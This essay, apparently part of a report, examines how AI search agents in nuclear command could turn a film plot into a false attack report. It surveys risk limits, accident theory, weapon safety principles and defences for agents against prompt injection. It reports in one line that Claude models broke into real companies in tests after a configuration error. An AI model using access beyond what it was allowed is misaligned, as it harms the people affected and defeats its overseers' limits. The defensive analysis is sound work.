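The officer's check can get worse by the largest factor without anyone noticing. Even a search engine that made a tenth as many errors wouldn't make up for an officer who can't see the evidence. Engineers may also use the search engine more if it improves, which would cancel some of the benefit.

The launch rule is the only link whose probability designers can set to zero. All search engines and officers make errors, but a government can decide that no software will prepare or send a launch order because of a database entry. The product of the probabilities is then zero, whatever the others are. This is a considerable advantage because nobody has measured the others.

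The zero applies only to this route. People can still read the false entry, believe it and order a launch themselves.

### A numerical limit on accidental launches

Reactor regulators have dealt with a similar problem for decades, and *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) proposes that nuclear-armed states borrow their approach. The United States and China would first agree on a general goal, that AI should not increase the risk of nuclear war. They would then set a measurable limit, such as keeping the risk of an accidental launch below 1 in 10 million a year.

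Analysts would draw an event tree for each mishap that could start an accident. In Saltini and Pan's example, an AI hallucinates data about a threat. Backup systems may correct the data, or operators may check it against the original warning data. If both fail, the false data becomes the basis for a recommended strike. The analysts would add up the risks from all the trees, and if the total exceeded the limit, designers would have to remove the most dangerous uses of AI or strengthen the safeguards.

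American regulators originally required reactors to have particular safety equipment and did not calculate how likely each accident was. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first large-scale attempt to calculate those likelihoods with event trees and fault trees, and regulators expanded their research into these methods after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. By 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had adopted the benchmark that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million years of a reactor's operation. The commission illustrates this style of regulation with a rule that requires a parachute to open above 5,000 feet but lets the designer choose between a ripcord and an automatic device.

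A limit of this kind would rule out some designs that a promise of human control would allow. A system whose officer sees only a summary still has a human in the loop, but it exceeds Saltini and Pan's limit by a factor of about 18,000. Even the original example, with its more careful officer, exceeds the limit by a factor of 365. To meet it, that system would need another check, fully independent of the others, that failed no more than once in 365 cases.

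The particular number is harder to justify. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) discusses the work of Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped found risk analysis and observed that people's acceptance of a risk can't be separated from how they perceive it. Analysts now distinguish individual risk, a single person's chance of dying in a given year, from societal risk, the chance of an event that kills many people.

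Societal risk is the relevant measure for nuclear war, and by that measure the proposed limit may be too loose. It is ten times stricter than the reactor benchmark, but a nuclear war would be far more than ten times worse than a reactor accident. If a mistaken launch led to a war that killed 100 million people, an annual risk of 1 in 10 million would mean an average of ten deaths a year. At 1 in 550, the average would be about 180,000. The reactor benchmark also applies to each reactor separately. If all nine nuclear-armed states only just met the limit, the annual risk for the world would be about 1 in 1.1 million. Saltini and Pan accept that governments might find even the lowest achievable risk too high.

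### Whether anyone can measure the risk

The main objection to a numerical limit is that nobody could show that a country had met it. History is too short. If an event hasn't happened in n years, the highest yearly probability that is still consistent with the record, at the usual 95% confidence level, is:

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For the 37 years from 1975 to 2012, this gives 8%. Those years without a mistaken nuclear war therefore rule out very little. A country relying on its record alone would need about 30 million such years to show that its risk was below 1 in 10 million.

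Expert judgement doesn't fill the gap. Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, notes that assessments of the likelihood of nuclear war rest largely on intuition and run from zero to certainty. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes a careful attempt to do better, in which 36 specialists and skilled forecasters estimated, one step at a time, how invented crises with North Korea, Russia or China might escalate. Their estimates of the chance that one crisis with China would end in a nuclear attack on a US state differed by 20 orders of magnitude. If that crisis happened once every second, the implied wait for an attack would be 11 seconds by one participant's numbers and more than 2,000 times the age of the universe by another's.

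Part of this spread comes from multiplication. Someone who puts the chance of escalation at 10% for each of five steps gets 1 in 100,000 overall, while someone who puts it at 1% gets 1 in 10 billion. Likewise, if each of the four probabilities in the Chicago example could be ten times higher or lower, the estimate could range from one launch every three years to one every 270 million years or so.

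AI makes the estimate harder. Jackson and colleagues point out that the traditional methods assume engineers can list in advance the ways a system might fail. Language models work in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that hide the error. An analyst drawing an event tree for a command centre might include a hallucinated missile but overlook a real film, and the total risk would then leave out that route. Bayesian networks, which can represent how one failure affects the chance of another, handle dependence better, but they still need probabilities that experts find difficult to estimate reliably.

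Some of the links can be tested, though. About 300 drills without a mistake would show, at the same confidence level, that an officer approves fewer than 1 in 100 false reports. Confirming the search engine's figure of 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 searches without a false report, or a month of ordinary use. The drills would have to include the software, because separate tests would miss failures that the software and the officer share. An officer who knows he is in a drill may be more careful than usual.

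People can sometimes agree on priorities without agreeing on the odds. Carnegie Endowment researchers calculated how much a 1% reduction in the chance of each step would reduce the chance of all-out war. The steps ranked fairly similarly across the three workshops, though the researchers acknowledge that this was partly because of how they defined the measure.

A numerical limit is therefore more useful for rejecting a design than for approving one. A design fails if the risk from known routes to a launch already exceeds the limit, because unknown routes can only add to it. Those unknown routes may still be dangerous even when the known risk is below the limit. Saltini and Pan concede that governments may find the risk impossible to quantify with confidence, and that event trees are poorly suited to human and organisational failures. They would keep the older principle of defence in depth,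 adding layers of safeguards that are very unlikely to fail together.

### Normal accidents and high reliability

Sociologists have argued since the 1980s about whether extra layers make dangerous systems safe. Charles Perrow set out the pessimistic view in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of a study of Three Mile Island. He thought serious accidents were unavoidable in the long run in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity means that parts of the system affect each other in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot see. Tight coupling means that one step follows another so quickly that nobody has time to intervene. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they result from the system's structure, not because they happen often. In his view, an added safeguard could even make a system more dangerous by making it more complex.

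A group of researchers in California came to a more hopeful view by studying organisations that had very few accidents in dangerous work, such as aircraft carrier crews and air traffic controllers. *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists the features of such organisations that these researchers consider important: having several independent channels for communicating and deciding, letting the people closest to a problem act on it, maintaining a strong safety culture, training constantly, and learning from near misses.

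The two theories make different predictions about nuclear weapons, and Sagan used formerly classified archives to test them in *The Limits of Safety*. American nuclear forces were a hard test for Perrow's theory because they had plenty of money, strict discipline and strong reasons to avoid an accident, and their record looked excellent. But Sagan found a long series of close calls, and he concluded that the evidence fitted Perrow's theory better.

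One of Sagan's cases involved a safeguard that could have caused a false warning. In the 1960s the Air Force kept a B-52 bomber flying near the warning radar at Thule in Greenland, so that if contact with the base was lost, the crew could report whether it had been attacked. In January 1968 one of these aircraft caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. If it had hit the radar, the crash would have cut off headquarters from both the base and the aircraft sent to watch it, as an attack would.

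Unrelated faults also coincided on 28 October 1962, near the end of the Cuban missile crisis, when a radar station in New Jersey reported that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Florida. A tape simulating such a launch was running at the station just as a satellite came over the horizon, and the operators confused the two.

Supporters of high-reliability theory can argue from the same history that the safeguards as a whole may be more robust than they look, because none of these incidents led to a nuclear explosion. Counting near misses can't settle the argument, because in each one some safeguard failed and either another safeguard or luck prevented an explosion. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) consider the high-reliability researchers' conclusions to be of limited use for complex, high-risk systems, and recommend a third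 approach that treats safety as a property of the whole system.

The automatic version of the Chicago system has both of Perrow's dangerous properties. A search tool built for one purpose affects a command log in a way its users don't expect, and only seconds pass between the search and the launch. But search agents make small mistakes every day, so staff would have far more errors to learn from than nuclear crews usually do. Staff would have to report those errors, and some might not, for fear of a reprimand like the one Petrov received. Removing the launch rule makes sense under either theory, since it gives people time to notice the mistake.

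### Published estimates of accidental nuclear war

Researchers distinguish accidental launches from inadvertent attacks. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) defines an accidental launch as one in which safeguards fail and a weapon is fired without direction from leaders, and an inadvertent attack as one in which a country mistakenly concludes that it is under attack and retaliates. The fully automatic version of the Chicago system is closer to an accidental launch, because no leader has concluded that the country is under attack. If a leader read the same false report and ordered a strike, the attack would be inadvertent.

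Barrett and colleagues estimated the risk of an inadvertent war between the United States and Russia. They drew a fault tree of the ways a false alarm could lead to a launch, in calm periods and in crises. To estimate how often false alarms occur, they used American records from 1977 to 1983. Officers in those years held between 43 and 255 missile display conferences, the first stage in assessing a warning, each year. The researchers assumed that a crisis as serious as the Cuban missile crisis would most likely occur about once in 50 years. They then ran the model 10,000 times, each time drawing the uncertain inputs at random from a plausible range.

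The median result was 0.9% a year, or about 1 in 110. The mean was 2%, and 90% of the results fell between 0.02% and 7%. Assuming that leaders would launch only during a crisis lowered the median to 0.3%.

Those numbers are probably too high in one respect. No leader has ever launched because of a false alarm, so the researchers had no examples from which to estimate the probability of such a launch. They treated every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then updated on past cases. After n cases without a launch, this method gives an average probability of 1/(n + 2). Barrett and colleagues knew of only one false alarm that had led a leader to consider an immediate nuclear response, the Norwegian rocket of 1995, and a single case would give 1 in 3. That seems far too high for a president facing an unexplained alarm in peacetime.

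Other features of the model lower the estimate. It leaves out many possible failures and treats most of its variables as uncorrelated, the assumption that made the first Chicago calculation look so safe. The model is better at comparing policies than at estimating the overall risk. In one test, both countries moved their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, which would give leaders more time to resolve an alarm, and the median risk fell from 0.9% to 0.3%.

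Baum, De Neufville and Barrett (2018) later covered a wider range of routes to war in *A model for the probability of nuclear war*, but they declined to give a probability because that would have taken more analysis than they could fit in one paper.

The most useful recent numbers come from a survey by Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* They asked 110 nuclear experts and about 40 "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting world events, how likely various nuclear detonations were before 2030. The questions covered all countries and excluded tests.

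| Type of detonation before 2030 | Experts' median (middle half of answers) | Superforecasters' median (middle half of answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Inadvertent | 1.3% (0.1% to 10%) | 0.1% (0.01% to 0.5%) |
| Accidental | 1.0% (0.01% to 10%) | 0.05% (0.01% to 0.3%) |

Averaged over the period, the median estimates for inadvertent use are roughly 0.2% a year for the experts and 0.02% for the superforecasters. Even the experts' figure, which covers more countries than the 2013 model, is well below that model's median. Superforecasters have the better general record, but nobody has a record of predicting nuclear detonations. In the same survey, experts put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe that kills at least 10 million people by 2045 at 5%, and superforecasters put it at 1%.

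The risk of 1 in 550 a year in the Chicago example would nearly double the experts' estimate for the entire world and would be about ten times the superforecasters' estimate.

### A false report in a briefing

The literal Chicago query is very unlikely, mainly because it needs a launch rule that no state has publicly adopted. If there were 1 chance in 1,000 that some state had installed such a rule, with an officer who sees only the summary, the risk of 1 in 550 would fall to 1 in 550,000 a year. (The 1 in 1,000 is invented too.)

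Besides leaders' reluctance to give up control, AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) gives a practical reason to think the chance is small. Nuclear targets are large and mostly selected in advance, so armed forces have little need for AI to choose them. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none about nuclear decisions. Neither point rules out a gradual drift towards a launch rule.

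The article's greater concern is misinformation that reaches human leaders. In a milder version of the Chicago query case, which requires no launch rule, an analyst copies the plot summary, or a less obvious falsehood, into a briefing that a leader reads shortly before deciding how to respond to a rival.

The same hypothetical system produces 36.5 false reports a year. If analysts copied 1 in 100 of them into a briefing, and their colleagues missed 1 in 10 of those, a false report of attack would reach a leader about once every 27 years. That is 1,000 times as often as the original example produces a launch. Most such reports would do no harm, because a leader would ask what the satellites and radars showed.

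The mistaken report about the Chinese ship's cargo shows that parts of this route already exist. False information has also fooled leaders. A Pakistani minister responded to an invented Israeli threat, and AI Frontiers reports that American and Pakistani leaders have reacted to AI-generated images and spread them online.

A leader who believed a false report could respond in many ways without launching, and some of them would be dangerous. For example, he might put nuclear forces on alert, which the other side could see and respond to. Alerts may come early in a confrontation. In the Carnegie Endowment's workshops, participants' estimates implied a 40% to 45% chance that fewer than 100 people would have died by the time an adversary put its nuclear forces on alert.

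The false report would be most dangerous if it arrived during a crisis, alongside a sensor alarm that seemed to confirm it. A leader with a few hours could have someone find the original page and learn that it describes a film, but a leader with ten minutes might count the report and the alarm as two independent warnings.

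## Safeguards that would break the chain

The United States has recorded 32 accidents with nuclear weapons, and none of them produced a nuclear explosion. This was partly luck and partly the result of a few design principles that engineers worked out in the 1960s and 1970s, which carry over fairly well to software. The devices inside the weapons would not stop the Chicago query, because a launch order based on a film plot can still be valid. Safeguards have to stop the plot earlier, in the networks, databases and procedures that turn information into an order.

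### How American weapons resist accidents

On 24 January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two nuclear bombs fell out of it. One came down by parachute with little damage. The breakup and the fall had damaged or activated three of that bomb's four safety mechanisms, and only a low-voltage switch, still set to "safe", stopped the firing signal from reaching the explosives.

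Drawing on such accidents, Donnell (2011) explains in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* that a bomb that falls by accident goes through almost the same conditions as one that a crew drops on purpose, so a device that detects a fall cannot distinguish between them. The device would correctly detect the fall, much as the plot summary correctly describes the film. Engineers needed a separate sign that somebody meant to use the weapon.

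Two more bomber crashes, in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968, scattered radioactive material. Wolfgang (2012), in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*, quotes the letter that followed in March 1968 from Carl Walske, who chaired the committee linking the military with the Atomic Energy Commission. It set limits on the chance of a nuclear detonation before a warhead receives the signal that prepares it for arming:

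- 1 in a billion over the warhead's lifetime, in normal storage and operation
- 1 in a million per accident, such as a crash or a fire

Sandia National Laboratories, which is responsible for the safety of American warheads as complete systems, developed three principles in response.

- Isolation means that a barrier keeps electrical energy away from the parts that set off the weapon.
- Incompatibility means that the signal for opening the barrier resembles nothing that an accident is likely to produce. Designers avoid 440-volt three-phase current, for example, because it is a common commercial supply.
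- Inoperability means that in a severe accident, some part that the weapon needs will break before the barrier does.

The gate in the barrier is called a strong link. It is a switch that can survive fire, impact and high voltage, and it opens only for the right signal. The part that breaks early is called a weak link. Wolfgang compares it to the small tube in a fire sprinkler, which has to melt long before the steel head does. Ideally the two links sit side by side, so that the same fire heats both.

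Modern warheads have two safety switches, called strong links, each unlocked by a different signal. Proving that a single switch fails only once in a million accidents would take tens or hundreds of thousands of test parts, more than Sandia would ever make for the weapons. Two switches that each fail once in a thousand accidents are much easier to verify, and together they meet the one-in-a-million limit as long as their failures are independent.

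### A signal that accidents cannot imitate

Engineers call the signal that opens a strong link the unique signal. *The Unique Signal Concept for Detonation Safety in Nuclear Weapons* (Spray and Cooper, 1992) compares it to the route through a maze with no way back. A typical signal has 24 steps, each an A or a B. The correct letter moves the strong link forward, and a single wrong one locks it in the safe position.

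If an accident produced As and Bs at random in equal numbers, it would hit on the right sequence about once in 17 million tries (2^24). But damaged equipment is seldom random. Suppose the designers had chosen 23 As followed by one B, and a faulty circuit happened to produce an A 23 times out of 24. The chance of the right sequence would then be:

(23/24)^23 × (1/24) ≈ 0.016

That is about 1 in 64. A strictly alternating pattern could be even worse, since a loose wire swinging between two contacts might reproduce it every time. Real patterns therefore contain equal numbers of As and Bs in an irregular order. Because the numbers are equal, a circuit that favours either letter is less likely to produce the sequence than one that generates both letters with equal probability.

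In the early 1970s engineers considered a simpler idea, the "forbidden format". They would pick one electrical pattern as the arming signal and ban it from every other device. According to Spray and Cooper, this failed because engineers would have had to check the entire weapon system, and they could not find a pattern that no designer would ever want to use. The word "confirmed" in the Chicago database is also a forbidden format, safe only as long as no other program writes it in that field.

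Spray and Cooper also insist that no equipment between the operator and the weapon should store the arming pattern, because a computer might fetch it by mistake while doing something else. They suggest keeping it on a separate component, such as a plug-in memory key, that the operator inserts only when the weapon is about to be used. The pattern doesn't have to be secret, because it guards against accidents and careless staff, while other devices deal with deliberate misuse.

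### Locks against unauthorised use

A permissive action link is a coded lock that prevents anyone from arming or launching a weapon without the right code. The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) records President Kennedy's decision to buy these locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those American forces held. The original worry was that an ally might use the weapons, according to Bellovin's *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (2004). The locks also protect against thieves and rogue soldiers. Recent versions take a code of 6 or 12 digits and permanently disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts.

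Coded locks work only if people use them properly. Bellovin writes that American missile bases had a launch control code by 1974 but set it to 00000000. The Air Force has denied this.

The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* adds that missile and submarine crews need a code from outside before they can launch. These measures address accidents and unauthorised use, two of the four routes to nuclear use described in *Nuclear Risk Reduction*, by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR. In the other two, a government uses the weapons deliberately, either in line with its nuclear doctrine or because a conflict has escalated. The American safeguards concentrate on the period before the president authorises nuclear use, as an article in War on the Rocks points out.

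None of these devices tests the reason for an order. Insiders summarise the requirements as the "always/never rule", which means a weapon must always work when the president authorises its use, and never otherwise. If he authorises a strike because of a false warning, a detonation counts as correct operation. Walske's limits do not cover that case either, because they apply only until the arming signal arrives.

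In the automatic version of the Chicago query, the codes are valid, and the crews who receive them cannot tell that no president was involved. The Department of Defense also requires a human to enter the signal of intent, so a search agent cannot be connected directly to a warhead. But a crew that believes the order is genuine will enter the signal.

### Keeping the search tool away from the codes

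A language model guessing at random would produce a particular 12-digit code on average once in a trillion tries. But if the model can read a file containing the code, those odds no longer apply, because it may copy the code whenever its task seems to require one. The rule against storing the arming pattern applies here too. Neither the model nor any program it can call should hold valid codes or have a connection to the channel that carries launch orders.

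Telling a model never to use the codes is a much weaker precaution. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) explains that language models process trusted instructions and untrusted data as a single stream of tokens. Developers have tried marking where the data begins and ends, but persistent attackers keep getting around the markers, so the limits have to be in ordinary software outside the model.

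One safeguard is least privilege, giving each program only the access its job requires. The operator's search tool needs to read public web pages and show text on her screen, but it doesn't need to write to the attack log. Removing that permission stops the accident because the tool can then show the film plot only to the operator, the one person who knows she was asking about a film.

Administrators sometimes set permissions incorrectly, though. A configuration error gave internet access to the Claude models that broke into real companies during tests. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop discussed air gaps, which are physical breaks between networks. With an air gap, the operator would search on one computer and read missile warnings on another that is not connected to it. Software could not copy the plot from one to the other, but a person could still retype it.

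Where data does have to pass between networks, engineers can join them with a one-way link. A typical one has a light source at one end of an optical fibre, a detector at the other, and no equipment for sending data back. The link's direction matters because armed forces often use one-way links to bring public information into a secret network without letting secrets out, and such a link would let the film plot into the secret network.

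Computer scientists describe the problem with two sets of labels. In *Flowsh* (2026), which applies them to AI agents, data is public or secret, and it is also trusted or untrusted. Two rules govern where it may go:

- Public data may flow into secret places, but secret data may not flow into public ones.
- Trusted data may flow into untrusted places, but untrusted data may not flow into trusted ones.

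The film plot is public, so a rule that protects only secrecy lets it into the command network and gives no protection against the Chicago query. A rule that blocks untrusted data keeps it out. A one-way link for the launch system should point outwards, so that the system could send status reports to other computers but receive nothing from them. Sensor data would arrive on separate lines.

### A field that web text cannot fill

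In the Chicago query, the database accepts "confirmed" from any program that can write to it. Designers could instead make that field accept only a message in a fixed format with a valid digital signature from a warning sensor. To sign a message, a satellite station's computer combines the contents with a secret key that only the station holds. The database then checks the signature with a matching public key, and the check fails if even one character has changed. The film plot has no signature, so the database would reject it, however convincing its wording. This would stop the accident at the second link, where software treats a search result as current fact. Designers could also require signed messages from both a satellite and a radar.

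A digital signature shows where a message came from and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the measurement in it is right. Signatures would probably have helped in June 1980, when a faulty chip changed zeros to 2s in NORAD's messages. If NORAD's computers had signed the messages before they reached the chip, the other command posts would have rejected the altered versions. In November 1979, signatures might have made the false alarm more convincing, because a test attack that entered the live system before the signing stage would have gone out with a valid signature. To prevent this, tests need separate keys that the live database rejects.

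The field would also be vulnerable to software that combines data. If a program reads radar tracks together with "other intelligence" and can sign its conclusions, it can turn a web page into a signed warning, so only the sensors' own computers should be able to sign.

Much of the information in a command centre is ordinary text, which signatures from sensors do not cover. Software can attach a provenance label to each passage, such as "public web page, article about a film", and keep it attached as the passage moves between programs. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) proposes a similar method for private data, in which software would mark the data when an agent reads it and block any action that would send it to an unauthorised recipient. When a program combines several sources, the cautious rule is to give the result the label of the least trusted source, so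 a summary of nine satellite reports and one web page would count as untrusted.

That rule soon becomes a nuisance, because everything an agent writes after reading one web page is untrusted. Staff are likely to ask for someone with the power to upgrade labels, and an officer who upgrades hundreds of them a day will not check each one carefully.

Somebody also has to assign the labels. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) tested a labelling system called FIDES on AgentDojo, a public collection of tasks and attacks for agents. The data had no explicit labels, so the researchers had to work out suitable ones. The Federation of American Scientists counts more than 200 programmes in the American nuclear command network, and labelling their data would be a far bigger job.

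### Agents that cannot act on what they read

Software developers have worked hard on prompt injection, a related problem in which an attacker hides instructions in a document that an agent will read. The film plot contains no instructions, so a filter for hidden commands would let it through. Designs that limit what untrusted text can cause are more promising, because they do not depend on whether anyone meant harm.

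*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a harmful action.

| Design | How it works | Would it stop the Chicago query? |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Yes, if the list has only "search and show on screen" |
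| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading anything untrusted | Not if the plan includes "record the result" |
| Map-reduce | Isolated models each read one document and return a restricted answer, such as yes or no, for a later step to combine | Not if "does this page report an attack?" gets a yes |
| Dual model | One model uses tools but never reads untrusted text, and another reads the text but has no tools | Not if the first model files the second one's answer in the log |
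| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, which then runs on the untrusted data | Not if the program copies the answer to the log |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's words once they have produced a query | No |

Only the action selector reliably stops the plot, but it can't respond to anything it finds. Several of the other safeguards protect the agent's choice of action but not the content of that action. In one example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, an assistant emails today's schedule to the user's boss. A malicious calendar entry can't make the assistant depart from its plan, but it can change the email's text. The Chicago query is also an error in content, since the agent does what its designers planned but records something false.

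The best-known example of the "code, then execute" design is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025. It separates a model that plans from one that reads untrusted text. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think the design may also make checking easier for people, because the program sets out where each piece of data goes. An officer could then see that the words in the alert came from a web search.

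Complete separation is too strict for some jobs. An agent that fixes software bugs but may not read the bug reports has to guess what is wrong. In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) relax the separation by letting the reading model send the acting model numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list, but nothing else. In their shopping agent, the reading model turns each customer review into two numbers, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for how relevant it is, and neither can carry a hidden command. The success rate of attacks on their shopping, scheduling and bug-fixing agents fell to zero, and the agents remained useful.

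Jacob and colleagues deliberately leave out attacks that mislead an agent with false information. For example, a fake review can still earn a product a high score. In a command centre, the film plot would produce "attack reported: true", which is a valid value. Restricting data types keeps sentences out of the launch system, but keeping out false information also requires a rule about sources, such as the sensor-only field.

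*L3M* (2026) describes a later design that adds an "unclear" answer. A program gives an untrusted page to a fresh model with no network access and asks it one question. The program accepts only "yes", "no" or "unclear", and counts any other reply, a failure or a timeout as "unclear". Each answer can therefore carry at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of information from the page. That is very little for an attacker who wants to take over an agent, but it would be enough to trigger a launch rule that needs only a "yes".

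These designs make agents less capable. *Twin Agent* (2026) points out that an agent that plans before it reads cannot easily use what it discovers along the way, so the approach is less suitable for long tasks such as software engineering. The approach would also hinder an intelligence analyst, whose job is to follow new leads. A launch channel does not need that flexibility. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues thought general-purpose agents built on the language models of 2025 were unlikely ever to offer reliable guarantees, and recommended narrow agents that combine several of the designs.

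### Rules for launch orders

A ban on software that prepares or sends launch orders works only if it survives years of upgrades. Bellovin, who has studied weapon locks, advises controlling access by finding the one path that everyone has to take and blocking it. For a nuclear launch, that path is the release of valid codes. If the codes are on a physical key in a safe, and two people have to take it out and insert it, faulty programs can't produce a valid order by themselves. The Chicago query would then stop at the third link, the connection to the weapons, even if every check on the data had failed. Officers could undo this safeguard by leaving the key in the reader to save time.

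The system also needs a safe default for when something is missing or unclear. A strong link locks after one wrong step, and a launch system could refuse to go further if a message is late, two readings disagree or the format is unfamiliar. States that fear losing their leaders in a first strike may want the opposite. For Perimeter, the Soviet retaliation system, losing contact with the leadership was one of the conditions for going ahead. An enemy might also exploit a safe default by jamming communications to keep the system locked. One way to counter this is to rely on submarine crews with their own instructions, because people can investigate a silence before acting on it.

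Somebody must also have clear authority to stop a mistake, which would break the fifth link in the chain. An operator who notices that she has typed in the wrong window should be able to cancel the query, and everything that follows from it, as easily as she sent it. In 1971 the first attempts to cancel a false national emergency message failed because they lacked the right code word, and in 2018 Hawaii's emergency agency had no correction ready for its false missile alert. A command centre could prepare cancellation messages with valid codes in advance and practise sending them.

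### Finding the faults in advance

Testing alone cannot make a nuclear weapon safe, according to Donnell. Realistic tests destroy expensive hardware, and no number of them would cover every possible accident. Sandia's designers instead combine fault trees with failure modes and effects analysis. In the latter, they list the parts of a system, ask how each could fail and trace what would happen next.

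An analyst who did this for the Chicago system wouldn't need to think of a film, because "the attack field receives text from something other than a sensor" covers films, hoaxes and training scripts. Donnell describes the same aim for warheads, which should be safe in accidents that nobody has defined precisely.

Sandia also tightens control over changes to any safety-critical part. A command centre could do the same for the attack field, so that no program could start reading or writing it without a review. That would help prevent a drift towards automatic launch. At Sandia, designers must prove their design is safe, and independent reviewers challenge them as early as possible.

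Governments can also examine the whole system in a fail-safe review, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative describes as a comprehensive, independent and periodic check for ways that nuclear weapons could be used by accident, by mistake or without authority. Writing for the initiative, Isabelle Williams argues that AI undermines some of the assumptions behind earlier reviews, including that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately. Williams also says that few people understand both advanced AI and nuclear operations. A supplier can update a model many times between reviews, so a major update should trigger a new review.

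The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* suggests that reviewers measure how often a model makes things up when given realistic data, attack the system as an enemy would, and watch operators use it when tired, distracted or under pressure. The memo also recommends adding AI specialists from two Pentagon agencies to the Nuclear Weapons Council, which oversees the American arsenal. For the Chicago query, a tester could put a real film synopsis into the search results during a night shift and see how far it gets through the system.

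Other countries would have to take the results largely on trust. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how inspectors once measured neutrons from warheads to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. No comparable measurement can show what an AI system will do. A government could demonstrate a physical key or an air gap to visitors more easily than a model's behaviour, though the visitors couldn't rule out a second connection elsewhere. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that security agreements should turn the principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards, and physical measures like these seem the most practical place to start.

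### Delay, recall and hotlines

A mandatory delay between a warning and an order gives people time to find an error. Ten minutes would have been enough in November 1979, when officials resolved a false alarm in under six. It would not have been enough in June 1980, when the Pentagon's screens began to show missiles 12 minutes after Strategic Air Command's did. A delay fails if commanders shorten it in a crisis, when false alarms are most dangerous.

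Nobody can recall a missile after launch, but armed forces fit test missiles with charges that can destroy them in flight. Some arms control advocates have proposed the same for operational missiles. The main objection is that an enemy who learned the destruct code could use it to stop a real retaliation.

Leaders can also telephone each other. Washington and Moscow set up a direct line in 1963, after messages took hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. In 1988 they agreed to notify each other before launching long-range missiles. These arrangements work only if the information reaches the right people. In 1995, Norway gave notice that it would launch a research rocket, but the notice did not reach the Russian radar crews.

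A denial over the hotline is weak evidence on its own. Suppose an innocent government always denies having launched, and an attacker denies it 95% of the time. By Bayes' theorem, a denial then lowers the odds of an attack by only 5%. Details that the caller can check, such as the published schedule of a test, are stronger evidence.

### Which accident each safeguard stops

The table compares how well the safeguards work against an automatic launch and against the milder accident, a false report in a leader's briefing.

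| Safeguard | Automatic launch | False report in a briefing | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong links and coded locks | No effect | No effect | A valid order |
| Search tool cannot write to the log | Stops it | No effect | A wrong setting |
| Air gap | Stops it | Slows it down | Someone retypes the text |
| Sensor-only field | Stops it | No effect | A program that signs mixed data |
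| Provenance labels | Stop it if software enforces them | Help readers notice | A summary without the label |
| Codes on a physical key | Stops it | No effect | A key left in the reader |
| Compulsory delay | Helps if someone is checking | Helps | Pressure in a crisis |
| Hotline | Usually too late | Helps | Distrust |

Engineers have several ways to stop the automatic version, and any one that worked would be enough. They can do much less about the briefing, because people are free to copy, summarise and believe what they read. Provenance labels are the only technical measure in the table that gives the reader of a briefing better information, which is a good reason to use them even though they are a nuisance.

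### The cost in speed and certainty

Safeguards near the start of the chain would do little to hinder the response to a real attack. Satellites and radars would send their data directly to the attack field, and checking a signature takes a fraction of a second. Losing web search would hardly matter, since the public would have little to report in the first minutes. The main danger is that an expired key could make the database reject a true warning, so crews would still need voice lines to the sensor stations.

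Safeguards between the president and the weapons are riskier than earlier ones, because any of them might block a valid order. If an order has to pass three extra checks and each wrongly stops 1 in 100 valid orders, about 97% get through (0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99). Three checks between the search engine and the attack log would not affect the president's orders. A state that worries about the reliability of its deterrent should therefore prefer to stop errors early.

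Supporters of AI in nuclear command often say it would give leaders more time. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' workshop replied that governments can gain time in other ways, such as changing doctrine, and recommended comparing these options with AI before adopting it. Deciding not to launch on warning, for example, would gain far more time than faster software could.

According to Bellovin, American commanders at first strongly opposed permissive action links, partly because they feared that the locks would make the weapons less reliable and partly because they resented the suggestion that they could not be trusted. They accepted the locks when they realised that locked weapons could go closer to the front line, since the Soviets could not use any they captured. Warning officers might likewise accept a sensor-only field because it would spare them false reports from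 a search agent.
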